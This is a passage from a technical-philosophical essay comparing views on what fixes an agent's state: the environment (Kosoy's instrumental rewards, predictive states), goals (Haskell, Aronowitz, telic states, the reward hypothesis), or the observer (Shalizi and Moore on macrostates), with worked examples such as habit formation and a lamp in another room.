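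Zhang and colleagues also treat histories as states, and they include the reward in the observation. They prove that two histories in the same causal state are bisimilar. In their introduction they describe causal states as equivalent to the coarsest bisimulation, which goes further than the theorem, because their definition of bisimulation labels only the rewards. In their example of a dishwashing robot, if the wallpaper is green after one history and blue after another, the robot's camera will deliver different images, so the histories belong to different causal states. The wallpaper doesn't affect the dishes or the reward for washing them, so bisimulation with only rewards as labels merges the two histories.

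## The case for letting the environment fix the state

On the first of the three views about where states come from, the environment determines them, regardless of anyone's purposes. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) gives this view its strongest form. It starts with agents that care about things they don't perceive. Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to prevent malaria in Africa and may never see the result. Clippy, an imaginary machine that wants paperclips to exist, doesn't see all the paperclips in the universe. The problem has since reached mainstream research. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, drops the usual assumption that an agent can always observe its rewards.

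Kosoy shows that the obvious model of Alice or Clippy, a POMDP whose reward depends on the hidden state, allows too much.

### A reward that no experiment can reach

Suppose an environment has a starting state worth 1/2, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. One of the agent's two actions always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad one. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it receives the same observation whatever happens. It can correct a mistake at any time by switching actions, but it can never find out whether it has made one. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, it expects 1/2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 5, while an agent that knew the right action would get 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

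Replacing each hidden reward with its expected value given the history makes the reward observable and leaves the expected total of every policy unchanged. In the example, however, the new reward is always 1/2, so even a fully informed agent could collect only 5. The agent's shortfall falls from 4.5 to zero although it has learned nothing. Averaged over the environments the agent thinks possible, this shortfall is called Bayesian regret, a standard measure of how well an agent learns. The replacement also turns a reward for something in the world into a reward for a history.

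Kosoy traces the problem to the good and bad states, which differ in their rewards but not in anything observable. It is as if Alice cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing, rather than about people in Africa, whose well-being someone can measure. Kosoy therefore proposes attaching rewards to states defined by their observable consequences.

### Instrumental states

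Kosoy builds instrumental states one step at a time. A one-step state gives the probability of each observation after each action. A two-step state adds, for every action and every observation that might follow it, the one-step state that results, and so on. An instrumental state is the whole infinite sequence. It contains the same information as a PSR that keeps the success probability of every test.

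If the agent knows its environment, each history leads to one instrumental state, and two histories lead to the same instrumental state exactly when they belong to the same predictive state. The definition also covers an agent that doesn't know its environment. Two environments can produce the same history and then behave differently, so the history alone doesn't determine the instrumental state. A reward that depends on this state therefore isn't a function of the history.

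Two properties make these states suitable for carrying rewards. First, any two distinct instrumental states give different probabilities to some outcome under some policy, so an agent that could repeat the experiment would eventually tell them apart. Second, a weighted average of two states is indistinguishable from a lottery between them. For example, if a fair coin toss decides which of two states the agent faces, the agent's predictions are those of the state halfway between.

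### Why the reward should be affine and continuous

Kosoy calls a reward on instrumental states an instrumental reward function if it is affine and continuous. Affine means that the reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν)

where μ and ν are instrumental states and p is a probability.

Three boxes each have one button and a light. When the button is pressed, box A always lights up green, box B always lights up red, and box C tosses a fair coin to choose between the two colors. If a fair coin decides whether the agent gets A or B, expected utility theory gives this lottery the average value of A and B. A single press can't distinguish the lottery from box C, so C must have that value too. Otherwise, the reward would depend on whether the coin was tossed inside or outside the box, which is one of the hidden differences Kosoy wants to exclude.

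This goes further than requiring a reward to depend only on the predictive state. Someone who enjoys suspense might prefer C to both A and B, and that preference depends only on predictions but isn't affine.

The restriction is less obvious with two buttons. Suppose the box works only once, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second buttons give green. The possible states form a square with p and q as its axes. Consider a reward of 1 if both buttons would give the same colour and 0 otherwise. The centre of the square, where p and q are both 1/2, is an even mixture of "both green" and "both red", which makes it worth 1. It is also an even mixture of "green, red" and "red, green", which makes it worth 0. An affine reward therefore can't value agreement between two experiments when the agent can carry out only one of them.

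Continuity limits the influence of the distant future. Suppose a lamp starts green and may turn red at some point, and the reward is 1 if it never turns red and 0 otherwise. The later the lamp turns red, the longer it matches a lamp that stays green, but its reward is still 0. This reward is therefore not continuous, and no finite period of watching could confirm that it is 1.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) describes a similar preference, which gives 10 points for pushing a button on any day and −10 for never pushing it. Demski is willing to count this preference as legitimate, and takes it as a reason to drop the requirement that an agent be able to compute the utility of a whole world, a requirement that implies a kind of continuity. Requiring continuity therefore excludes preferences like this one, although it has some benefit for a learning agent.

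### Rewards as experiments

That something is a theorem. Let π be a policy that may decide to stop, and that does stop sooner or later with probability 1 in every environment. Let r be a bounded score for the record h that it leaves behind. Together they define a reward for the state μ in which the experiment began:

R(μ) = E[r(h)], where h is the record of running π from μ

Kosoy proves that every reward defined in this way is continuous and affine. Conversely, every continuous and affine reward comes from some such experiment. Instrumental rewards are therefore exactly the rewards that an agent can estimate without bias by running an experiment that ends.

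Suppose the reward for the box with two buttons is 0.75p + 0.25q. The agent presses the first button with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, and scores 1 for green and 0 for red. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, the average score is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which equals the reward. Each score is either 0 or 1, but it estimates the reward "without bias", meaning that the errors cancel on average.

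The easier half of the proof shows that experiments give continuous and affine rewards. The reward is affine because the average score over a lottery between two states is the weighted average of the states' own average scores. Kosoy also proves that if an experiment is certain to stop in every environment, then for any fixed positive probability there is a length that no environment can make it exceed with at least that probability. Events beyond a certain length therefore hardly affect the average score, so the reward is continuous.

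For the other half, Kosoy approximates the reward by one that depends only on the first few steps, then adds corrections that depend on more and more steps. A finite experiment can estimate each correction. The agent picks one of these experiments at random, favouring the larger corrections, and scales up the score to make up for those it didn't run. For rewards between 0 and 1, the scores stay between −2 and 2.

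The experiment estimates the reward of the state that existed when it began, and it may destroy that state. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy and an opaque box full of scrap metal. Levers outside the box control mechanical arms that can bend the metal into paperclips, while mice run around inside and cause damage. The levers make sounds that hint at what is happening inside. Clippy can open a shutter and look in, but this makes the arms thrash and ruin whatever they have made. To have paperclips, Clippy must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned the few times it looked.

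Clippy's reward depends only on the present condition of the box, though the reward isn't a signal and what Clippy has seen doesn't settle it. On Kosoy's account, this reward is legitimate because Clippy *could* open the shutter now, whether or not it ever does.

When a system has finite rank, an instrumental reward is a fixed weighted sum of the success probabilities of the PSR's core tests. The float-reset problem has infinitely many predictive states, but its rank is 5, so five weights determine the reward of every state.

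### What the view has in its favour

The main attraction is that the states no longer depend on the modeller's labels. Kosoy defines a map that takes each state of any POMDP to an instrumental state, which consists of everything the POMDP predicts from there. If the agent observes only whether the two-motor machine is working or jammed, the map sends "working on motor 1" and "working on motor 2" to the same instrumental state, so no instrumental reward can favour one over the other. An engineer who didn't know about the second motor would arrive at the same instrumental states.

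The same map undoes state augmentation when the added memory doesn't affect predictions. The designer of the coffee robot can add a bit that records whether someone has asked for coffee. If people who asked will thank the robot and people who didn't will look puzzled, the bit changes the predictions, and the map keeps its two values as separate states. If everyone will react alike, and the reward isn't itself an observation, the bit changes no prediction. The map then sends both values to one instrumental state, and adding more such bits creates no new instrumental states.

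Instrumental rewards also help when an agent's model of the world changes. Kosoy cites de Blanc's work on "ontological crises", in which an agent adopts a new model and has to translate goals stated in terms of the old one. An instrumental reward needs no translation, because it already assigns a value to every state of every model with the same actions and observations.

An instrumental reward is hard to write down because knowing what a particular model's states are worth fixes the reward only for those states and their mixtures. Usually many instrumental rewards agree on those but differ elsewhere. Kosoy suggests choosing the one whose experiment and score have the shortest description, but leaves open the question of how to choose.

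The other argument for the view is about learning, and it uses a second theorem of Kosoy's. The theorem concerns an agent that sees labelled states without knowing what the labels mean. For example, a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight can tell the metals apart but doesn't know which is heavier until it does an experiment. Kosoy's learning algorithm alternates between ordinary activity and running the reward experiment. Its average loss per step, compared with an agent that knows the environment, shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. In the three-state example with the unobservable reward, the same loss approaches 1/2. The theorem assumes that no mistake is permanent and that the experiment's expected length is bounded.

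All this is a good reason for someone building a learning agent to avoid rewards that no experiment can detect, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could have such preferences. The three-state example proves that an agent can't learn to satisfy one, but it doesn't show that the preference is meaningless or confused.

### Rewards that also depend on the history

Kosoy considers a wider class of rewards, called semi-instrumental rewards, R(h, μ), which may depend on the observable history h as well as the instrumental state μ, and must be continuous and affine in μ. Suppose someone values a bicycle in good repair, but only if they didn't steal it. They can test whether the bicycle is in good repair, but whether they stole it depends on the history. The agent can still estimate such a reward by experiment as long as it remembers the entire history. If it forgets, it may never be able to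 estimate the reward again.

Semi-instrumental rewards have the same problem that Shah raised about utility over histories. Shah's reward for conforming to a given policy depends only on h, so it trivially meets the condition on μ. Kosoy notes that for any policy and any prior beliefs, it is easy to construct a semi-instrumental reward that makes the policy optimal. Without further assumptions, we therefore can't use such rewards to distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour.

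Kosoy suggests that instrumental rewards are a better model of what people mean by goal-directed behaviour, since they depend only on the state of the environment. Being optimal for one of them "seems like a stronger condition". The post doesn't prove this or work out which policies fail the condition, so the suggestion rests on ruling out one construction that would have made every policy pass.

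### What the agent can't value after its death

Kosoy also raises the most serious objection to the proposal. In the example, a bodyguard robot built to keep one person alive can stop assassins' bullets only with its own body. If this gives the person time to escape, sacrificing itself may be the best thing the robot can do. But its reward has to depend on what it could go on to observe, and it could observe nothing after being destroyed.

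The formal model assumes that actions and observations never end, so it cannot represent death without modification. The simplest way to add death is to introduce a special observation that the agent never receives before death and always receives afterwards. Every future after death then looks the same, so death is a single instrumental state with a fixed reward. The robot might prefer death to watching the person die, but its preference would be just as strong if the bullets were going to pass straight through its body.

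Kosoy considers several repairs. In one, the dead agent becomes a "ghost" that still receives observations of the physical world, though its actions have no effect. For instance, an AI connected to a camera in a room might expect the video to continue after its own shutdown, because a world where the video continues is simpler to describe. Different outcomes after the agent's death would then produce different observations. Kosoy calls this a very fragile construct that is unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour. The repair preserves the definition of state only by making the agent predict observations it will never receive.

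Another repair is to allow unobservable rewards. The model includes many dead states, which all produce the same observation but have different rewards, and the agent maximises its expected reward given its prior beliefs. This handles sacrifice easily. However, the agent has no guarantee of learning, and finding its best policy is computationally intractable. The repair also brings back states that differ only in their labels, which instrumental states were meant to remove.

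A third option allows arbitrary rewards only in dead states. While the agent lives, rewards must depend only on the instrumental state. Since the agent can't learn about death from experience, Kosoy combines this with delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can consult an external advisor who knows about irreversible dangers. The experiment for estimating rewards must also be known to be safe. Kosoy thought it plausible that such an agent would provably learn, but left the proof for later.

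Even if the proof succeeds, the value of the agent's death would depend on the advisor's beliefs rather than on the environment's observable behaviour. Kosoy speculates that human self-sacrifice may work this way, with people relying on the judgement of those around them about a world they will not see. This model allows self-sacrifice by individuals but not by humanity as a whole.

The bodyguard example is damaging because the preference is so ordinary. Whether the person survives is a fact about the future that others can check, and predictive states are supposed to keep everything that matters about the future. The robot's state omits this fact only because the robot won't be there to observe it.

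### Kosoy's later position

By 2023 Kosoy no longer relied on instrumental states alone. In the overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Kosoy again describes the fact that any policy maximises a utility function tailored to it as an unsolved problem. The proposed solution lets utility functions depend on the entire history, not only on the state, and uses a penalty for complexity to rule out contrived ones. A policy counts as an agent to the extent that some utility function, together with the prior beliefs that go with it, is much simpler to describe than any policy that does as well by it. A function that merely rewards following the policy is about as complex as the policy itself, so it doesn't make the policy count as more of an agent.

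Kosoy now offers two frameworks for what values are about. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes agents that reason about which computations the physical universe is running. Such agents can value computations regardless of who observes them. The original theory awkwardly implied that an agent couldn't assign negative value to the running of a computation, but a note added to the 2023 overview reports a seemingly satisfactory solution.

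The other framework is called hidden rewards. The agent starts with its own list of states and a reward defined on them, and each environment it considers possible comes with a translation into that list. Unlike instrumental rewards, hidden rewards are easy to specify, but they can be impossible to learn, as in the three-state example. The 2023 overview describes the agent's list of states as an arbitrary or subjective feature of its values. This creates a new problem, because an arbitrary list may restrict what the agent can expect to observe, and the real world may not fit those restrictions.

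Kosoy therefore looks for "undogmatic" lists, which are compatible with every possible pattern of observations, and gives the instrumental states as proof that one exists. When the overview first appeared, Kosoy didn't know whether a finite list could be undogmatic and still support learnable rewards that don't reduce to observable ones. A later note in the text describes a way to construct many examples, some of them finite.

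## The case that goals help fix the state

Someone whose preferences depend on the past has to remember part of it to choose well, even if the environment's state is fully visible and Markov. Predictive states leave that part out when it doesn't change any forecast. In a July 2026 paper, Haskell uses the preferences to derive how much such a person must remember, instead of leaving that to the modeller.

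### The least memory a preference needs

Haskell's decision maker chooses how much to consume in each of a finite number of periods. Each period also has a physical state, such as boom or slump, and the present state determines the probabilities of the next one. A history lists the physical states and the amounts consumed so far. A continuation plan sets consumption now and for every possible sequence of later physical states. The decision maker ranks pairs of a history and a plan, and so can compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one.

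Two histories h and h′ belong to the same preference-augmented state if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- For every continuation plan f, the decision maker is indifferent between f after h and f after h′.
- If the same consumption and the same next physical state follow both, the two longer histories again belong to the same state.

The definition starts with complete histories, which are equivalent if they have the same utility, and works backwards. The preference memory is whatever the resulting state contains beyond the physical state. In effect, the construction is a bisimulation of histories, with the physical state and the value of every plan as labels.

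Under the third condition, the current state, the consumption and the next physical state determine the next state. Causal states have this property automatically. Haskell has to require it, because each period has its own ranking, and two histories could give every plan the same value today but different values tomorrow.

One of Haskell's examples is habit formation, in which people enjoy consumption only to the extent that it exceeds what they are used to. Suppose the utility of consuming c is √(c − z), where z is the habit stock, and the stock moves halfway towards each year's consumption:

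next z = ½z + ½c

The stock starts at 1, the economy is booming throughout, and the decision maker doesn't discount the future. Two years have passed and two remain. The last two columns give the total utility of two plans for the remaining years:

| Past consumption | Habit stock now | Plan: 10, then 10 | Plan: 7, then 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 11 | 6 | 3.41 | 3.35 |
| 5, then 9 | 6 | 3.41 | 3.35 |
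| 1, then 1 | 1 | 5.12 | 5.28 |

With a stock of 6, for example, consuming 10 gives √4 = 2 and raises the stock to 8, so consuming 10 again gives only √2 ≈ 1.41.

The decision maker doesn't need to remember how the first two pasts differ. The habit stock is 6 after both, every plan has the same value after both, and equal consumption from then on keeps the stocks equal. The third past needs a separate state because it reverses the ranking of the two plans. The preference memory is therefore only the habit stock. If utility were √c, all three pasts would belong to one state. They also belong to one predictive state if the only observations are of the economy, which takes the same course whatever this person consumes.

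Haskell proves that the preference-augmented state is minimal. A decision maker could instead record the consumption of every past year, but any summary that supports the same year-by-year evaluation of plans must subdivide Haskell's states. Exactly one map takes the reachable states of such a summary onto Haskell's states while preserving the values of plans and the updates. Shalizi and Crutchfield's result for causal states has the same form, but it concerns prediction rather than the evaluation of plans.

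The theorem applies to one fixed numerical utility, and Haskell's proof that year-by-year evaluation is possible requires several axioms. The most important is dynamic consistency, which rules out people who predictably overturn their own plans. The second condition in the definition is also stricter than choice requires, so the minimal memory for evaluating plans can be larger than the minimal memory for choosing among them. Suppose a bereaved person finds every plan slightly worse than before but ranks all plans in the same order. Haskell's theory requires separate states for the histories with and without the loss, although the person would choose the same plan after either.

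### What it means to have nothing to remember

On this account, preferences are Markov exactly when the preference memory is empty, so that all histories ending in the same physical state belong to one class. Ordinary discounted expected utility meets this condition. For other preferences, the size of the memory measures how much they depend on the past. The bicycle owner who cares only whether the bicycle was stolen needs one bit, and the person with a habit needs one number.

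The memory also contains beliefs, not only tastes. In one of Haskell's examples, the decision maker's tastes never change, but they are still learning how the economy moves between states. The probabilities they assign to rival models depend on what they have seen, so they belong to the memory. A memory that isn't empty may therefore mean only that someone is still learning. In another example, a single number for anxiety is both the subjective probability of disaster and a source of displeasure, and Haskell points out that observed behaviour may not distinguish these two roles.

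The larger difficulty is that Haskell takes the physical state as given and "not subject to reduction". The theory finds the smallest addition to that state, and the size of the addition depends on what the state already includes. Haskell notes that models often treat wealth as a physical constraint, but in several examples he treats it as part of taste, because being rich may change how much people enjoy what they consume. In a model that counted wealth as physical, the same preferences could be Markov. A habit stock is also ambiguous, since a doctor might regard a smoker's tolerance for nicotine as a fact about the smoker's body.

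The question of what fixes the state therefore arises again for the physical state. One answer is to use the predictive state as the physical state. The preference memory would then hold whatever the preferences need that prediction doesn't, and a supporter of the environment-first view could use Haskell's theory to determine how history-dependent a given preference is. Anyone who thinks that goals also shape the physical state needs a further argument.

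### Values in the way people divide up possibilities

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives such an argument for human beings. It starts with Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but she still thinks of Shabbat as separate from the rest of the week, starts a new day at sunset, and plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" Someone who asked "spicy or not?" might well choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because her explicit values are secular but some of her old values remain in her state space, the set of situations and options that she distinguishes when she plans.

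The obvious objection is that a state space only reflects values located elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some machines. Suppose an engineer builds three robots for a set of hedge mazes, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out and one to clear obstacles from the paths. The engineer can score each candidate state space by the quality of the best plan it allows, minus the cost of computing with it:

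value of a state space = expected utility of its best plan − computing cost

The trimmer needs to represent the hedges' height, while the navigator needs only a floor plan. Anyone who saw only the three state spaces could guess which robot had which job. But Aronowitz sees no reason to locate any of the robots' values in their state spaces, because the rewards came first and determined those spaces.

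Human state spaces have origins other than current rewards. Aronowitz cites a 2018 experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tended to mark a new event when the direction of motion changed, and German speakers did not, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. These divisions also change slowly, because revising them whenever values change would take a lot of effort. A person's current rewards therefore neither cause nor fully predict how they divide up possibilities. Aronowitz concludes that the division is itself part of valuing.

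In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single with double panes, although he knows a visible coating matters much more to birds. On the usual account, he values birds but has set up the problem badly, whereas on Aronowitz's account, he is ambivalent about birds if he does this consistently, and he could become coherent by changing either his categories or his explicit values.

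The experiment shows that some divisions don't come from rewards, but that doesn't make them values, since it would be odd to say that French speakers care more than German speakers about changes of direction. Masha's case is more convincing because her categories came from rules she once cared about, but an old habit of planning could explain it just as well.

Aronowitz's argument is about simplified states that people use because their time and memory are limited. Aronowitz says it therefore doesn't apply to ideal agents. Masha's situation would also have the same predictive state whichever question she asked about lunch. If Aronowitz is right, her past and present goals influence which summary of that state she uses.

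### States made entirely from goals

A more radical proposal drops the physical state altogether. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, start with the set of possible histories. An agent's policy and its environment together give each history a probability, and a goal is a ranking of these probability distributions. Two distributions A and B belong to the same "telic" state (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) if the goal ranks them equally:

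A ~ B if and only if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) use six routes from home to a park to illustrate how goals help fix the state. If you only want to reach the park, all six routes belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the same six routes form two states, one containing the routes that pass your favourite café and one containing the rest.

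The 2025 paper also argues that the physicist's notion of state depends on a goal. A pendulum's angle and angular velocity make up its state because physicists and engineers want to predict and control its motion. On this view, the predictive state is the one that suits forecasting, and it is no more the true state than one suited to another goal.

This is the best argument on the goal side, but the forecaster's goal has an advantage over others. Anyone who knows the probability of every future observation under every course of action can evaluate plans for any goal that concerns future observations. A rat that knows where both food and water are can use the same state whether it is hungry or thirsty, but a state that records only the chance of reaching food won't help it find water. The forecaster loses this advantage only for goals that concern the past or things the agent will never observe.

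Goals alone can also produce states that serve those goals badly. The 2023 paper applies telic states to rats that smelled an odour, then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. In each block of trials, one well gave more sugar water or gave it sooner, and the rats got no signal when this changed. Amir, Niv and Langdon describe a rat's goal by a weighted score that counts large versus small amounts, short versus long delays, and right versus left pokes. They chose the weights that best matched each rat's behaviour. Compared with simulated rats that chose sides at random, real rats had significantly larger weights on large amounts and short delays, but not on side.

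In this model, a rat's telic state consists of all histories with the same length and score as its own. Suppose the score gives no weight to side, and one rat has just had a large amount from the left well while another has had the same amount from the right. Their scores are equal, so they are in the same telic state. But on the next free choice, the first rat should probably go left and the second right. The 2025 paper concedes that grouping histories in this way loses information, need not give Markov states and may not lead to the best choices. A state that is useful for acting has to keep whatever information predicts success at the goal, and the environment determines which information does.

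The number of telic states also depends on how finely the agent can tell outcomes apart. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) gives the example of an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to finish near 2 and not near −2. The agent notices a difference between the probabilities of these two outcomes only if it is at least 0.1. There are therefore three states, one each for policies that favour the good region, the bad region and neither. When the good region moves to 2.5, the agent can no longer reach the first state with a limited adjustment to its usual policy, so the learning algorithm adds an intermediate goal, which makes four states.

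### Putting goals before environments

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. The definition doesn't refer to the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. Bowling and colleagues ask when a goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton suggested all goals do.

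If a ranking satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, some function u gives the utility of every history. A reward is then easy to construct. Let the reward for a step t after history h be the utility that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, so the hypothesis holds trivially. But each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward, which in their paper means one that depends only on the latest observation and action. The axiom requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. If A is better than B by 4 and γ(t) is ½, then t followed by A must be better than t followed by B by 2. They prove that a ranking satisfies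 all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward can express it, possibly with a discount that varies from step to step.

The coffee robot's preferences violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a cup costs 0.1 to make and a requested cup is worth 1. A colleague is typing, and the robot either brings coffee or waits. Without an earlier request, bringing coffee is worse than waiting by 0.1. If a request is added to the start of both histories, bringing coffee is better by 0.9. Multiplying −0.1 by a γ(t) between 0 and 1 cannot give 0.9, so the preference is history-dependent.

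This distinction is substantive, and it depends on what the agent observes, not on the environment's dynamics. If a screen in the office displayed all unserved requests, the latest observation would include the bit the robot was missing, and the same wish would satisfy the axiom.

Bowling and colleagues contrast their approach with 2021 work by David Abel and others, which started with an environment whose Markov states were already fixed. Some goals then have no Markov reward. For example, in an environment with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies might be exactly those that choose different actions in the two states. A Markov reward that made both of these policies optimal would make both actions optimal in each state, so the unacceptable policies that always repeat one action would be optimal too. Bowling and colleagues show that this goal also violates their fifth axiom,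 and report that Abel and others later accommodated it by constructing a new state.

### If every goal brings its own state

Supporters of the environment-first view can reply that defining states entirely by goals removes the distinction it was supposed to explain, between Markov and history-dependent preferences. Suppose two histories count as the same state whenever a given preference evaluates each continuation the same way after both. That preference then depends only on the state by definition, so every preference is Markov. This includes even Shah's reward for conforming to an arbitrary policy, so we can infer nothing about behaviour from the fact that a preference is Markov.

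This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the distinction between Markov and history-dependent preferences to predict what an agent will do, because that requires a state that the agent's preferences can fail to fit. It doesn't refute Aronowitz or Amir, Niv and Langdon, who want to explain how people and animals think and don't need a class of history-dependent preferences.

The same reply doesn't work against Haskell or Bowling and colleagues. Both can call some preferences history-dependent because both hold something fixed while the goal varies. Haskell fixes the physical state, and Bowling and colleagues fix the latest observation and action. The reply therefore shows that what is held fixed can't come from the goal being classified, but not that it must be the predictive state. Bowling and colleagues' version needs only a list of possible observations and actions, which depends on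 the agent's interface as much as on the world.

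## The case that the observer helps fix the state

Predictive states need the same list, because they predict only the observations that an agent's sensors can deliver. The theorems about causal states hold for any set of sensors, so they can't determine which set to use. On the third view of where states come from, nothing in the environment determines this either, so the observer has to supply part of the answer.

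### An old dispute about heat

Physicists faced a version of this problem when they began to explain heat by the motion of molecules. A microstate of a gas specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is a set of microstates that agree on a few measurable quantities, such as pressure and volume. Macrostates determine how much work an engine can do, yet they also depend on which quantities someone chose to measure.

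*Reducing Thermodynamics to Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics* (2022) illustrates the freedom this leaves with a microstate just inside the boundary between two macrostates. If we move the boundary slightly, the microstate belongs to the other macrostate, although no molecule has moved. The physicist E. T. Jaynes went further and argued that entropy, which physicists calculate from macrostates, only measures our ignorance about the molecules. In *What Is a Macrostate?* (begun in 2000, published in a journal in 2024), Shalizi and Moore reply that an ice cube would then melt because someone had become sufficiently ignorant of it.

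According to *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019), physicists are free to choose which quantities to use and how finely to divide them, but once they have chosen, the entropy gives an objective answer to a question that interests people. Shalizi and Moore make a similar distinction between what the observer chooses and what is objective, and they use causal states to define it exactly.

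Their observer starts by choosing some variables that it can measure and wants to predict. This choice is subjective. If adding past readings to the present ones would improve its predictions, the observer divides its states more finely, either by measuring something new or by keeping track of the past. It can stop once the present state predicts future states as well as the full history would, which is the Markov property. For any starting variables there is a single coarsest division at which it can stop, and the physical dynamics, rather than the observer, determine that division.

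The Markov property alone would not be enough, because a single group containing every microstate also has it. The starting variables rule out that grouping, as labels do for bisimulation.

### When the present readings are enough

Present readings and causal states sometimes group histories in the same way. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, the present pressure, volume and temperature predict their own future values as well as any record of the past could. Different instruments can also lead to the same states. If the number of molecules is fixed, someone who measures pressure and volume distinguishes the same macrostates as someone who measures temperature and entropy.

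In other cases the causal states are finer than the readings. A piece of iron's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields that came before, so a physicist who knows only the present field can't predict it. The physicist could predict it by recording all the earlier fields or by measuring the iron's present magnetisation. Shalizi and Moore show that many variables can usually fill such a gap. Adding any of them to the original readings produces the same causal states, so the choice is a matter of convenience. Sometimes no instrument can measure any of them, and the observer has to rely on the record of past readings.

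Spin glasses, disordered magnets in which neighbouring atoms pull one another in conflicting directions, are a harder case. Their responses to magnetic fields vary over sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency, so their memory of past treatment is very long. Shalizi and Moore argue that a present state can still replace the record of that treatment, but it has to give the probability of each semi-stable arrangement the atoms can settle into.

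The causal states can also be coarser than the readings. Some liquid crystals consist of rod-shaped molecules that point, on average, along a common direction. The two ends of a rod are interchangeable, so "up" and "down" describe the same arrangement. An observer who didn't know this would record one or the other at random, and could merge the two without predicting any worse. The causal states also depend on the time between readings. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of gas whose pressure and energy an observer measures once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between readings that one reading doesn't help predict the next, and all histories fall into a single causal state.

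The liquid crystal doesn't fit Shalizi and Moore's summary of their proposal. They describe good macrostates as the coarsest self-predicting *refinement* of the observer's groups, but a refinement can only split groups, and the liquid crystal's causal states merge them. This difference can change whether a preference is Markov. Suppose an observer watches a fair coin land once a second and likes to see heads. The coarsest refinement keeps heads and tails apart, so this preference is Markov. The causal states merge them, because neither result helps predict later tosses, so the same preference is history-dependent unless the present observation counts separately from the state.

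### Several good descriptions of the same gas

Physicists have well-tested theories of the same gas at several levels of description, whereas we would expect a single level to be correct if the environment alone fixed its true state. Shalizi and Moore compare two levels for a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, with a fixed number of atoms. At the coarser level, only the internal energy fluctuates, and its entropy is 33.3 bits. The entropy of the microstate is about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. At each level, the current state is enough to predict later states at that level, so both descriptions are made of causal states, but for different starting variables.

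A much larger share of the information in the energy, the smaller description, is useful for prediction than in the microstate. Over a millisecond, 4.4 of the energy's 33.3 bits are new uncertainty, and the other 28.9 bits, or 87%, carry over from the present value. For the microstate, the share that carries over is about half over a nanosecond and practically zero over a millisecond. Shalizi and Moore call a coarser description emergent if it is more efficient in this sense than the finer one it can be calculated from.

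However, efficiency can't select the right level by itself. A quantity that never changes, such as the unknown number of atoms in a sealed jar, is perfectly efficient but leaves out almost everything we want to know about the gas. Shalizi and Moore don't propose to select one level. Someone who wants to predict currents inside the jar needs the density at each place, while someone who wants only the average over the jar can ignore such details. The two descriptions coexist because they answer different questions. The subjective choice therefore includes what the observer wants to know as well as what its instruments can detect, which gives goals some influence even on this view.

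Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask when a coarse level is self-contained, meaning that knowing the finer details wouldn't improve predictions about it. A program that adds two numbers is an example, because the result depends on the numbers and not on the electron spins in the transistors. The dynamics determine which levels are self-contained, but usually several are. They form a lattice, a hierarchy in which some levels are coarser versions of others, running from the full microscopic process to a trivial level with a single state. Two independent machines running side by side are each self-contained, and neither is a coarser version of the other.

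Still, some variables work better than we would expect if the choice were arbitrary. Temperature is useful for almost every kind of material, including materials whose atoms behave in completely different ways. Shalizi and Moore say they can't explain this. Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó's *How macrostates come about?* discusses a suggestion by the philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker that human senses happen to distinguish many of the same sets of microstates that obey thermodynamic laws. Creatures with other senses might have found other laws, or might have had to build thermometers before finding ours. Such overlaps give an observer a reason to prefer some variables, but they don't show that the environment has only one state.

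### A lamp in the next room

An example with two buttons shows what this means for preferences. One button turns on a lamp in the next room and the other turns it off. Both spring back after use and have no other effect. The agent can press either button or wait. Each step with the lamp on adds 1 to the agent's utility, and each press subtracts 0.1.

Suppose first that the agent has a camera in the next room. If the agent waits, the camera will show light after a history in which the agent last pressed "on" and darkness after one in which it last pressed "off". The two histories give different predictions, so they belong to different predictive states. The agent's preference depends only on which of these states it is in, so the preference is Markov.

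Without the camera, every future looks the same to the agent whichever button it pressed, so there is only one predictive state. The agent's preference assigns 1 to some histories in this state and 0 to others, which makes the preference history-dependent. The lamp, the wires and the agent's wish are unchanged, but a wish that was about the state of the world is now formally about which button the agent last pressed.

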